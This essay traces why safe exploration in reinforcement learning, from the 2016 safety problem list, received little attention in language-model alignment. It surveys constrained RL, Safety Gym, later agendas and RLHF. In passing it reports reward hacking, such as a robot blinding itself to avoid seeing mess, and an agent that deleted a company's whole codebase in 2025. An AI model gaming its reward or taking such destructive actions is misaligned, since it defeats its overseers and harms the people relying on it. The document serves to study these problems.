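# Why safe exploration gained little traction in the alignment of frontier language models

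## What is safe exploration, and why was it on the 2016 list of safety problems?

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error while keeping the harm it does along the way within acceptable limits. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the results. Researchers had worked on it for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed it among five practical research problems. Academics have since produced a sizeable literature on it, but researchers have taken it up far less in the alignment of frontier language models, the effort to make the most capable text-generating systems behave as intended.

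### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to make actions that led to high reward more likely. An episode is one complete attempt at a task.

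Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built some very simple examples in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent occupies one cell of a board no larger than ten cells by ten, and can move left, right, up or down. On several of the boards, the agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal cell, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or has taken 100 steps. A policy that reaches the goal in ten steps therefore scores about 40, and one that takes thirty steps scores about 20.

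At the start, the agent does not know where the goal is, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Even an agent with a workable policy needs to explore. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) describes an office robot that carries each piece of rubbish to a bin outside the room and comes back for the next. This works, but a robot that never experimented would never discover the small bin inside the room, which would let it collect everything first and go out once.

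Common methods of exploring are crude. Under epsilon-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it rates best, but on a small fraction of steps it takes a random one. Under R-max, it treats anything untried as promising. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method includes any way to avoid danger.

Small risks add up quickly under such rules. Suppose an agent acts at random on one step in twenty, and one random action in fifty is fatal to the robot. Each step then carries a 0.001 chance of a fatal action. The chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one fatal action. A thousand steps is a very short run. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained their two simpler simulated robots for ten million steps. To have a 99% chance of completing a run of that length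 without a fatal action, an agent would need a risk per step of about one in a billion.

### The problem as the 2016 paper states it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from the poor design of real-world AI systems. The definition covers both clumsy mistakes and skilful exploits, and later writers disagreed about which of the two to worry about. The paper sorts its five problems by where the design went wrong and illustrates all of them with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

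| Problem | What went wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the environment | Knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | The true objective is too expensive to check often | Must decide what to throw away with few chances to ask the owners |
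| Safe exploration | The objective is right, but the agent does not yet know what its actions do | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| Distributional shift | The objective is right, but conditions differ from those in training | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

Safe exploration is a distinctive problem because the harm comes from the agent's ignorance, and exploring is how the agent is supposed to learn. In the wet mop example, the robot's reward need not be wrong, and a robot that understood water and electricity would never put the mop in the outlet. Amodei and colleagues think a little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid such harm. They give the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers. That person needs to know very little about tigers to see which is safer. They also warn that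 more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random exploration, since an agent that follows a bad plan coherently over many steps may do more damage than one that acts at random.

The paper describes safe exploration as avoiding consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring, which implies that some harm is acceptable if exploring is valuable enough. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), lists safe exploration first and gives the stricter example of an agent that learns to get around without ever falling off a ledge. Later work uses both standards, which lead to quite different mathematics.

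Engineers in 2016 mostly dealt with the problem by hard-coding safeguards. A learning helicopter, for instance, might have a fixed routine that overrides its policy and spins up the propellers whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, and they reviewed six broader approaches.

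The paper describes several ways to make exploration safer. An agent can maximise something other than average reward, such as its worst-case result, to give rare disasters more weight. It can learn from an expert's demonstrations, which may remove the need to explore or at least provide a baseline policy that the agent departs from only slightly. It can explore in simulation and act more cautiously in the real world. Designers can let it explore freely in a region where even the worst action does limited harm, such as when a quadcopter is high enough for someone to rescue it. If they have a trusted policy and a model of the environment, they can allow any action from which the trusted policy could recover, so a dive is acceptable if there is still time to pull out. A person can also check risky actions. The paper also called for a suite of toy environments with varied pitfalls for comparing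 these methods, which the Safety Gym benchmark partly provided in 2019.

### Simulators and irreversible errors

In an Atari game the worst an exploring agent can do is lose points. The same holds for any training that takes place wholly inside a simulator: a crash costs the time needed to restart the program, and the agent can crash a million times. A simulator thus removes the exploration-time hazard, meaning harm to the outside world from an action tried during training. (The finished policy may still be dangerous once someone puts it to work.)

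Ray and colleagues acknowledged that simulators had made most of reinforcement learning's successes possible. But they expected that nobody would be able to build a faithful enough simulator for tasks involving people or very complex systems, so developers would have to train agents directly in the real world. They based their claim that safe exploration should be a critical focus of research on this forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the techniques may still be sound, but they are much less urgent.

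Trial and error only works if the robot can try again, so it fails when an error is irreversible. Sodhani's robot damages a stained floor by scraping it with a wire brush, but the floor can be repaired and the robot has learned something. A robot that destroys itself learns nothing more. In an example from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a factory arm flails at random near a worker because its training has just begun, and resetting the arm would not undo an injury to the worker.

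Some researchers defined safety as reversibility, meaning that an agent is safe if it can always return to any state it has visited. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objects that this definition forbids good irreversible actions, such as a kitchen robot cooking a meal, along with bad ones. He grants that it works well enough for some robotics problems.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

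The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI shows why this is difficult with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving may be profitable. If the fine is too heavy, the car may never learn to drive at all. Ray and colleagues add that a designer cannot tell before training what collision rate a given fine will produce. Even if the fine eventually produces a careful driver, the car may still drive recklessly during training.

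Constrained reinforcement learning turns the procedure round. The designer states the acceptable amount of harm, and the algorithm finds the fine:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, and J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the total reward and total cost it collects in an average episode. Cost is a separate signal from reward, typically 1 for each step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. A person chooses the limit d. Ray and colleagues proposed this formalism as the standard for the field, and used episodes of 1,000 steps with a limit of 25.

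Because the limit applies to an average, it allows some very unsafe episodes. A policy that behaves safely in 39 episodes and unsafely on all 1,000 steps of the fortieth has an average cost of exactly 25 and satisfies the constraint. Researchers have therefore also written constraints on the probability of a very high-cost episode, on the average cost of the worst few episodes, and on each state separately.

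Most algorithms solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable fine:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between two moves. The algorithm improves the policy for the current value of λ, then measures the cost and corrects λ by a step size α times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit:

new λ = old λ + α (J_c(π) − d), or zero if that is negative

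Suppose the measured cost is 40, the limit is 25 and the step size is 0.01. The excess is 15, so λ rises by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15, say from 0.50 to 0.65. Now suppose a shortcut gains the agent 0.6 in reward but involves one unsafe contact. Before the update, the shortcut was worth 0.6 − 0.50 = 0.10, so training encouraged it. It is now worth 0.6 − 0.65 = −0.05, so training discourages it. If the cost later drops to 20, λ falls by 0.05 and the agent gets a little more freedom. Some versions are cruder. In one experiment, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) raises the multiplier by 0.01 after an episode that breaks the constraint and lowers it by 0.01 after one that does not, regardless of the size of the violation.

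The method suits harms that people will accept up to a limit. For harms they will not accept at all, d has to be zero, and the method then works poorly. Cost is never negative, so with d at zero the excess is never negative either, and λ can never decrease. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that Lagrangian methods with a limit of zero trained unstably and failed to reach a reasonable reward. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also sets the limit to zero for the methods it compares with its own, so researchers are still working on the strict version of the problem.

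A more basic objection is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and the constraint does not cover any hazard the designer forgets. Critics said that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answered that an algorithm can learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured, without running an experiment, that prohibitions would carry over between tasks better than goals do, because "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

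### Why the whole training run counts

A finished policy can meet the limit even if the agent broke it thousands of times during training. This is partly because the multiplier, λ, rises only after the algorithm has measured a violation, so the correction follows the harm. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, note that the proofs of convergence for these methods require λ to change more slowly than the policy. The agent may therefore go through many unsafe versions of the policy before the penalty takes full effect.

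After that the cost tends to oscillate. Because λ adds up past violations, it stays high for a while after the cost has fallen, and it can sink too low before the cost climbs again. Stooke and colleagues damped these swings with a standard control engineering technique, making λ also respond to the current size of the violation and whether it is growing or shrinking. They also wrote that safe exploration ideally requires J_c(π_m) ≤ d for every policy π_m, not only the last one.

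Suppose an agent trains for 10,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with a limit of 25 unsafe contacts per episode on average. It averages 100 in the first 2,000 episodes and 20 in the remaining 8,000. The finished policy is within the limit, but over the whole run the agent has made 200,000 + 160,000 = 360,000 unsafe contacts, when the limit would have allowed 250,000. The final average leaves out the harm done earlier in training, which would matter if each contact dented a real car.

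For this reason Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. In the example the rate is 0.036, while the limit corresponds to a rate of 25/1,000 = 0.025. They concede that the measure has flaws. A run whose costs vary widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and a long run can average away early damage. In the example, another 30,000 episodes at a cost of 20 would bring the rate down to 0.024, below the limit, without undoing any of the earlier damage.

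Practice has often been looser than this. The 2023 trajectory-optimization method keeps λ fixed during training, partly to encourage exploration, and adjusts it only at test time, accepting some violations during training as a result. This is sensible in a simulator but would be hard to defend outside one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) argues that the measures in current benchmarks either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. It proposes measuring the longest unbroken stretches of unsafe steps, on the view that consecutive unsafe steps are worse than the same number scattered through training.

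### Shielding and human intervention

Two other families of methods try to stop an unsafe action before the agent takes it. In shielding, a checker between the policy and the environment lets each proposed action through or substitutes a safe one. The helicopter's hard-coded climb is a rudimentary shield, and later versions replace a dangerous action with the nearest one that a learned model predicts to be safe. A shield works from the first episode, but only against dangers that its rules or its model cover. In human intervention, a person does the checking and overrides the agent when necessary. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that an agent may explore too much, or too fast, for anyone to keep up. Checking ten million steps at one second each would take a person 116 days without sleep. The agent would therefore have to judge which actions are risky enough to refer, and it would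 need something harmless to do while waiting for the answer.

### Why it looked central in 2016

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared when reinforcement learning was producing some of the most striking results in AI, in video games and in Go. Amodei and colleagues expected such agents to move into richer environments and act with less supervision, and they thought each trend would make accidents more likely. They saw relatively limited potential for harm in systems that only output recommendations to human users, such as speech systems, but thought a machine in direct control of an industrial process could do damage that people might be unable to correct. If advanced AI was going to learn by acting directly in the world, training it would itself be dangerous, and researchers would need a way to do it safely.

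Safe exploration also suited the purpose of the list. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion of AI risk as hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. Researchers could study safe exploration without any assumptions about superintelligence, for example by putting an agent in a small simulated world with a ledge and counting how often it fell. The problem already had a substantial literature, and Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of the problems they discussed, although researchers had yet to try some of the older methods on deep neural networks.

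This expectation lasted for some years. Ray and colleagues listed robots, autonomous vehicles, power grids, recommender systems and programs that answer medical questions as places where reinforcement learning might cause harm, but their test environments contained only robots. OpenAI had a Safe Exploration team at the time, which Achiam thanks in his thesis, and the company's November 2019 announcement invited readers to apply for jobs working on the problem.

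## How little traction did it gain, and where?

DeepMind and OpenAI both took up safe exploration in the three years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), and each released software for studying it. A 2021 research agenda that two of the paper's authors helped write does not use the phrase in its main text. University researchers kept publishing on safe exploration throughout this period.

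### The island and the robots

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind made safe exploration one of the eight problems in their gridworld suite. In their test, a robot on a small island has to walk to a goal cell without stepping into the water, which would break it and end the episode. At every step the agent receives c(s), the distance in moves from its current state s to the nearest water, and it has to keep c(s) above zero from the first step of training onwards. This is stricter than constrained reinforcement learning, which usually limits the average number of violations rather than forbidding them all.

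The suite separates environments where the reward leaves out something the designers care about, such as not pushing a box into a corner, from environments where the reward is correct. The island environment is of the second kind, like the wet mop example.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment, and concluded that neither could solve the suite satisfactorily. Ordinary practice, as in Rainbow's settings, was far from what safe exploration requires. In most of the environments, Rainbow's exploration rate, the fraction of actions it took at random, fell linearly from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps. The rate averaged about 0.5 over that stretch, so the agent took about 455,000 actions in the whole run without regard to how close the water was. Leike and colleagues listed many remedies from the older literature,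 but had seen little work that combined them with deep learning.

OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in November 2019, was a much larger effort to fill that gap. Ray and colleagues noted that the gridworld suite had only one environment for safe exploration. They cited six papers from 2017 to 2019 on keeping an agent within its constraints while it learns, and complained that nobody could tell which methods worked best because researchers used different environments and measures.

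Safety Gym runs in a physics simulator, and each environment combines one of three robots with one of three tasks. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a flat surface. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight. Doggo walks on four legs. In Goal, the robot travels to a marked area. In Button, it presses the highlighted button out of several. In Push, it moves a box into a marked area. After each success, the program sets a new target.

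Each of the nine combinations has three levels of difficulty, for a total of 27 environments. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and lets researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 form the benchmark itself. They contain different mixtures of forbidden patches of ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins, packed more densely at level 2. The program rearranges the layout for every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

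Ray and colleagues measured the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. They ranked any agent that broke the cost limit, however well it did the task, below every agent that kept to it.

### What Safety Gym found

The experiments compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard methods that maximise reward and ignore cost. Two more added a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable penalty on cost, to those methods. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates the penalty from scratch at every update by solving a small optimisation problem over policies close to the current one. It is meant to keep every intermediate policy within the cost limit, as safe exploration requires.

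The table gives averages over the 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1 in each column. "Excess cost" is how much the final policy's cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
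| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Suppose PPO ends with 100 unsafe steps per episode in an environment where the limit is 25, an excess of 75. An excess cost of 0.593 then means about 44 steps over the limit, or 69 unsafe steps per episode. An excess cost of 0.018 means slightly more than one step over the limit, or about 26 unsafe steps per episode. Unlike CPO, the Lagrangian methods roughly kept to the limit.

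OpenAI called this surprising, since it overturned an earlier result in the field. That result came from the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, whose lead author, Achiam, also shared first authorship of the Safety Gym paper. Ray and colleagues blamed errors in CPO's approximations and inferred that the new environments were harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. They had tuned each class of algorithm by hand and used only three random seeds per environment, and warned readers not to take the scores as the best each method could do.

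The winning methods were more cautious than PPO but earned only a quarter to a third of its reward. They barely learned on Doggo, where PPO with a multiplier scored 0.0 and TRPO with a multiplier scored 0.054, although plain PPO taught the same robot to walk to its targets. Constrained learning could produce a careful robot when moving about was easy, but it mostly failed when the robot had to learn to walk and to be careful at the same time.

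An agent could score perfectly on the benchmark and still do a great deal of damage. The limit was 25 unsafe steps in every 1,000, so Doggo, which trained for 100 million steps, was allowed 2.5 million unsafe ones. Ray and colleagues recognised that a method that learns only from fresh experience, without a memory of past events or a model of its surroundings, has to keep having accidents to know what an accident is. They recommended work on agents with memories and models, and expected substantial progress to need new insights.

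The case for Safety Gym rested on the forecast that poor simulators "will cause a shift towards training RL agents directly in the real world". In announcing the benchmark, OpenAI added that the need for safe learning would arise "whether in robotics or internet-based tasks". The software included no internet-based tasks, since every agent in it is a robot and every danger is a place or an object. OpenAI also expected that developers would one day measure safety as routinely as accuracy, and that governments might base standards on those measurements.

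### Laboratory work after Safety Gym

Work continued on a small scale for a few years. Achiam co-wrote the 2020 paper on steadying the Lagrange multiplier and finished his thesis in 2021.

DeepMind researchers tried a different approach, in which the agent learns what is dangerous before it acts. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues used a learned model of the environment to generate possible behaviours for a user to rate, so the agent could learn about unsafe states without visiting them. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied the method to a three-dimensional world seen from the agent's viewpoint. A neural network learned to simulate the environment from safe runs that people had recorded, and people then rated behaviour in the simulation. The agent trained this way behaved unsafely roughly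 a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning. The approach avoids the circularity that Ray and colleagues described, but it needs people who can already do the task safely.

All of these projects concern agents that move through a simulated space. None of them trained a language model.

Even in 2019, only a minority of safety researchers were interested in safe exploration. Ray and colleagues described deriving an agent's objectives from human data as a mainstream direction in AI safety research, and they had to defend constrained learning against researchers who doubted that it addressed alignment at all. But the laboratories' publications don't show everything they did. A company may isolate its training machines, which addresses some hazards of exploration, without ever writing a paper about it.

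### What became of the 2016 list

Research agendas better show what safety researchers thought worth working on, because their authors have to choose which problems to include. The easiest check is to search each agenda for "safe exploration". If a phrase that headed a section in 2016 is absent five years later, the writers no longer saw it as a separate problem to recommend to newcomers. The search doesn't show why they dropped it, and it misses any work that continued under another name.

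*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) is the fairest comparison because it was written to update the 2016 list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written. It presents "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems" under four headings: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (which includes cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions). The phrase "safe exploration" does not occur in the main text.

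Traces of safe exploration remain under the heading of alignment. In a passage on unintended consequences, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest designing agents that prefer reversible actions, and teaching systems to abide by constraints, "be less brazen, and act cautiously". These properties are desirable in any agent at any time. The passage does not cover the problem raised in 2016, that an agent may have to do harm to learn what is harmful.

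Hendrycks and colleagues explain their selection only in general terms. They concentrate on unsolved problems and add new ones that arose with large pretrained models, such as unexpected abilities. They do not discuss why they omitted safe exploration, but they probably thought other problems mattered more. The Safety Gym results two years earlier make it implausible that they considered safe exploration solved.

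By 2024 the subject had changed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, grouped under the scientific understanding of language models, the methods for developing and deploying them, and their place in society. The frequency of a reinforcement learning term in a paper this broad is weak evidence of the idea's traction, because a low count might show only that the paper is about a different kind of system.

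Agents were again at the centre of attention by July 2026, when more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026). The paper covers the building of safe systems under seven headings: training data, honesty, hazardous capabilities, resistance to attack, models with downloadable weights, agents, and interaction between agents. None is about harm that a system does while it is learning.

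The closest match to safe exploration is sandboxing, which Casper and colleagues define as limiting how an agent can directly influence the world. A sandbox would protect the world from an exploring agent as well as from a finished one, but their example is of a finished agent, which deleted the entire codebase of the software company using it in July 2025. They list sandboxing among the things that safer agents need, along with ways of identifying agents and better safety tests.

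The other four problems from 2016 have fared better. The table shows where each of the five appears in the two later agendas. The matching is approximate because the agendas divide the subject differently.

| Problem in 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Casper and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A section on unintended consequences | Named as a risk when specifying what a system should do |
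| Reward hacking | "Proxy gaming", with its own discussion | Keeps its name, with its own discussion |
| Scalable oversight | Honest models, and checks on claims that people cannot verify quickly | Verifying oversight that developers have handed to AI systems |
| Distributional shift | A section on rare and extreme events | Robustness to unfamiliar inputs |
| Safe exploration | A few words on constraints and caution | Sandboxing and safer agents, without reference to learning |

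This comparison makes it harder to argue that the whole 2016 list went out of date. Reward hacking also began as a problem about reinforcement learning agents, illustrated with a cleaning robot, and ten years later it was a standard topic in work on language models. Researchers found instances of it in the new systems and kept the name. Safe exploration was on the same list but did not become a standard topic in that work.

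Casper and colleagues mention a similar problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Academics in that field have made progress on avoiding conflict and miscoordination, but nobody has yet applied their techniques to frontier systems. Safe exploration may therefore be one case of a wider gap between reinforcement learning research and the development of language models.

### The academic record

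In universities the picture is almost the reverse. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they address. "Unsafe exploration" came fifth of eight categories:

1. Noise and outliers in the data
2. Lack of monitoring
3. Misspecified systems
4. Lack of control enforcement
5. Unsafe exploration
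6. Adversarial attacks
7. Distributions that change over time
8. Undesirable behaviour

Unsafe exploration ranks above adversarial attacks, one of the best-known topics in machine learning security. Undesirable behaviour is the rarest category in the peer-reviewed literature, although it includes the concerns most closely associated with AI alignment. It covers papers on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards, and papers on superintelligence.

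Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms tend to occur together in titles and abstracts. They found four clusters: safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, adversarial attack and defence, and a broad group of papers about people and society. They illustrated each kind of risk with two highly cited papers, and the Safety Gym paper is one of the two for unsafe exploration. OpenAI's benchmark thus became a standard reference for a field that OpenAI's own researchers did little to continue. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the well-known work on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback in a different category, lack of control enforcement.

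The ranking depends on how the two authors collected and labelled the papers. They searched two databases of published research, Web of Science and Scopus, for terms such as "reinforcement learning" together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". A paper on safe reinforcement learning matches that search almost by definition. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works. They then read through these and discarded all but 383. They excluded papers that applied only to a very particular domain, which worked against safe exploration because it would remove some work on individual robots.

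Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their review covered few preprints, although AI safety research often appears first in that form, and no discussion on online forums. These omissions are the main distortion, because alignment researchers at the laboratories often publish there. The review is therefore good evidence that academics work on unsafe exploration, but a poor guide to the topic's share of all safety research. It also stops at 1 November 2023, before laboratories began training language models as agents on a large scale.

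Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's category is broad. It includes broken constraints, unintended behaviour caused by a wrongly specified reward, and errors by systems that keep learning after release. Amodei and colleagues would have classed some of this as reward hacking. A paper may also use the vocabulary of safe reinforcement learning but address only the finished policy. The 2023 trajectory-optimization method, for example, allowed violations during training. A count of papers in the field is therefore an upper estimate of the work on harm during learning.

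The field kept going. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists both AI Safety Gridworlds and Safety Gym among its standard benchmarks, and credits such benchmarks with helping the field move towards real-world use. In 2023 a group at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym, and OmniSafe, a library of algorithms to go with it. New methods have appeared every year since, including those in the 2025 and 2026 papers on constrained learning already described.

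Some of this work directly addresses harm during learning. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) starts from the same weakness as the island test, that epsilon-greedy exploration takes random actions wherever the agent is. The agent carries a model into a new environment and uses it to recognise situations where a random action might be dangerous. It explores freely except in those situations, where it switches to a safe policy, which may be a fixed set of actions or a request for a human to take over. ActSafe, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, follows the advice of Ray and colleagues to give the agent a model of its surroundings. The agent uses optimistic estimates of what it might learn from unfamiliar actions and pessimistic estimates of whether they are safe. Under certain mathematical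 assumptions, it provably stays within its constraints throughout training.

Academics have mostly done this work in simulation, which Ray and colleagues expected to become inadequate. The 2024 method was still tested on navigating a grid, seven years after DeepMind introduced its island environment. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that most studies in the safe reinforcement learning cluster test their methods in simulation, and that research on testing robots and other embodied systems in the real world "remains relatively limited".

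## Is there anything hazardous to explore when a model only produces text?

The simplest explanation for the neglect of safe exploration is that a language model has nothing dangerous to explore. A robot can break itself or hit someone while it learns, but a language model only writes text, and a bad answer does no damage if nobody reads it or acts on it. Whether this explanation holds depends on where the text goes, which differs between stages of training.

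### Learning from text that already exists

A language model's policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits this policy to text that people have already written, much of it from the internet. The loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so reducing the loss means raising that probability. The model does not have to write anything during this process, so it takes no actions and does not explore.

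Supervised fine-tuning works in the same way on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at doing what users asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Learning from demonstrations was one of the remedies for unsafe exploration in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", but language model developers adopted it because it gave them a model that could follow instructions at all.

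Developers can also train a model on human preferences without any exploration. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses answers that people have already compared, so developers don't need to sample from the model during fine-tuning. A model had to write those answers and people had to read them, but that happened before training began.

### Learning from the model's own answers

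Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does involve exploration, because the model learns from answers that it has just written. Ouyang and colleagues used it after supervised fine-tuning, in two steps. Their contractors first ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these comparisons. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores corresponds to a probability:

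P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that a person would prefer A about 73% of the time.

In the reinforcement learning step, the program picks a customer's prompt at random and the language model writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and the episode ends. PPO, one of the algorithms OpenAI tested in Safety Gym, then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The language model is exploring in the ordinary sense of the word, because it tries answers before their scores are known.

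| Stage of InstructGPT's training | Prompts | Training signal | Where the sampled answers went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | Answers that contractors wrote | There were none |
| Reward modelling | 33,000 | Contractors' rankings of sampled answers | To the contractors |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,000 | The reward model's scores for fresh answers | To the reward model |

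RLHF trains a language model on text it generates during training, so it isn't "offline" training, which means learning from a fixed dataset. The early literature does use the word, but more narrowly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used RLHF to train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, to write summaries and to continue passages from books in a given style. In what it called the offline case, people compared only samples from the original model, and the reward model stayed fixed after that. In the online case, people kept comparing fresh samples throughout training. The language model explored in both cases, producing two million samples in each run, whereas the researchers used at most 60,000 human labels.

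Training the model to continue book passages involved a lot of trial and error. The model generated two million continuations of 24 tokens each, so it chose a token 48 million times. By comparison, the simpler robots in Safety Gym trained for ten million steps. OpenAI counted every unsafe step those robots took, but nobody needed to count unsafe tokens, because most of the continuations went only to a reward model for scoring.

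The structure of the task also rules out irreversible errors. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a "bandit environment", meaning that each episode is a single decision with no effect on the next episode. A robot that walks into the water on DeepMind's island can no longer reach the goal, whereas a language model that writes a terrible answer gets a low score and moves on to another prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, even argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, partly because the task has no state for the model's actions to change.

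Developers can discard a bad answer after the model has written it. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers, and the program discards the unacceptable ones or keeps only the one that the reward model scores highest. A text filter can therefore inspect the whole answer, while a shield has to judge a robot's action in advance because a fall can't be undone.

The harm in text also depends on what someone does with it. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. They noted that toxic text could do harm in a chatbot but might be useful for training a program to detect toxicity. Ray and colleagues had used false answers about medical emergencies as an example of what a safely exploring system should avoid. During RLHF training, however, a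 false medical answer goes to a scorer or a contractor, not to a patient.

### What the KL penalty allows

RLHF does include something that resembles a limit on exploration. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from the one it started as. If π0 is the starting model, π is the model in training and y is an answer, the objective is to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π0)

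where E[r(y)] is the average reward of answers sampled from π. The KL divergence, KL(π, π0), is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models are identical. The developer chooses β, which sets the price of moving away.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula, which Korbak and colleagues use to compare RLHF with Bayesian inference:

π\*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

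Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A short proof appears in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). Rearranging the formula gives r(y) = β log π\*(y) − β log π0(y) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels the π0 terms and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

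Suppose the starting model gives some harmful answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5β higher than all the other answers, which have equal scores. The best policy multiplies that answer's probability by exp(5), or about 148. (Z is 1.00015 and makes almost no difference.) A million samples would then contain the harmful answer about 148 times instead of about once. If the developer doubles β, the same score gap is only 2.5 times the new β, and the factor falls to exp(2.5), or about 12. Without any penalty, the best policy would give the harmful answer every time, because it scores highest.

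An advantage of 5β can be quite small. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles, they used a β of 0.1 and scaled the reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output, so 5β was half a standard deviation. However, training does not reach the optimum at once. In a test with a smaller model and a known reward, they found that the model was still significantly short of the optimum after two million samples.

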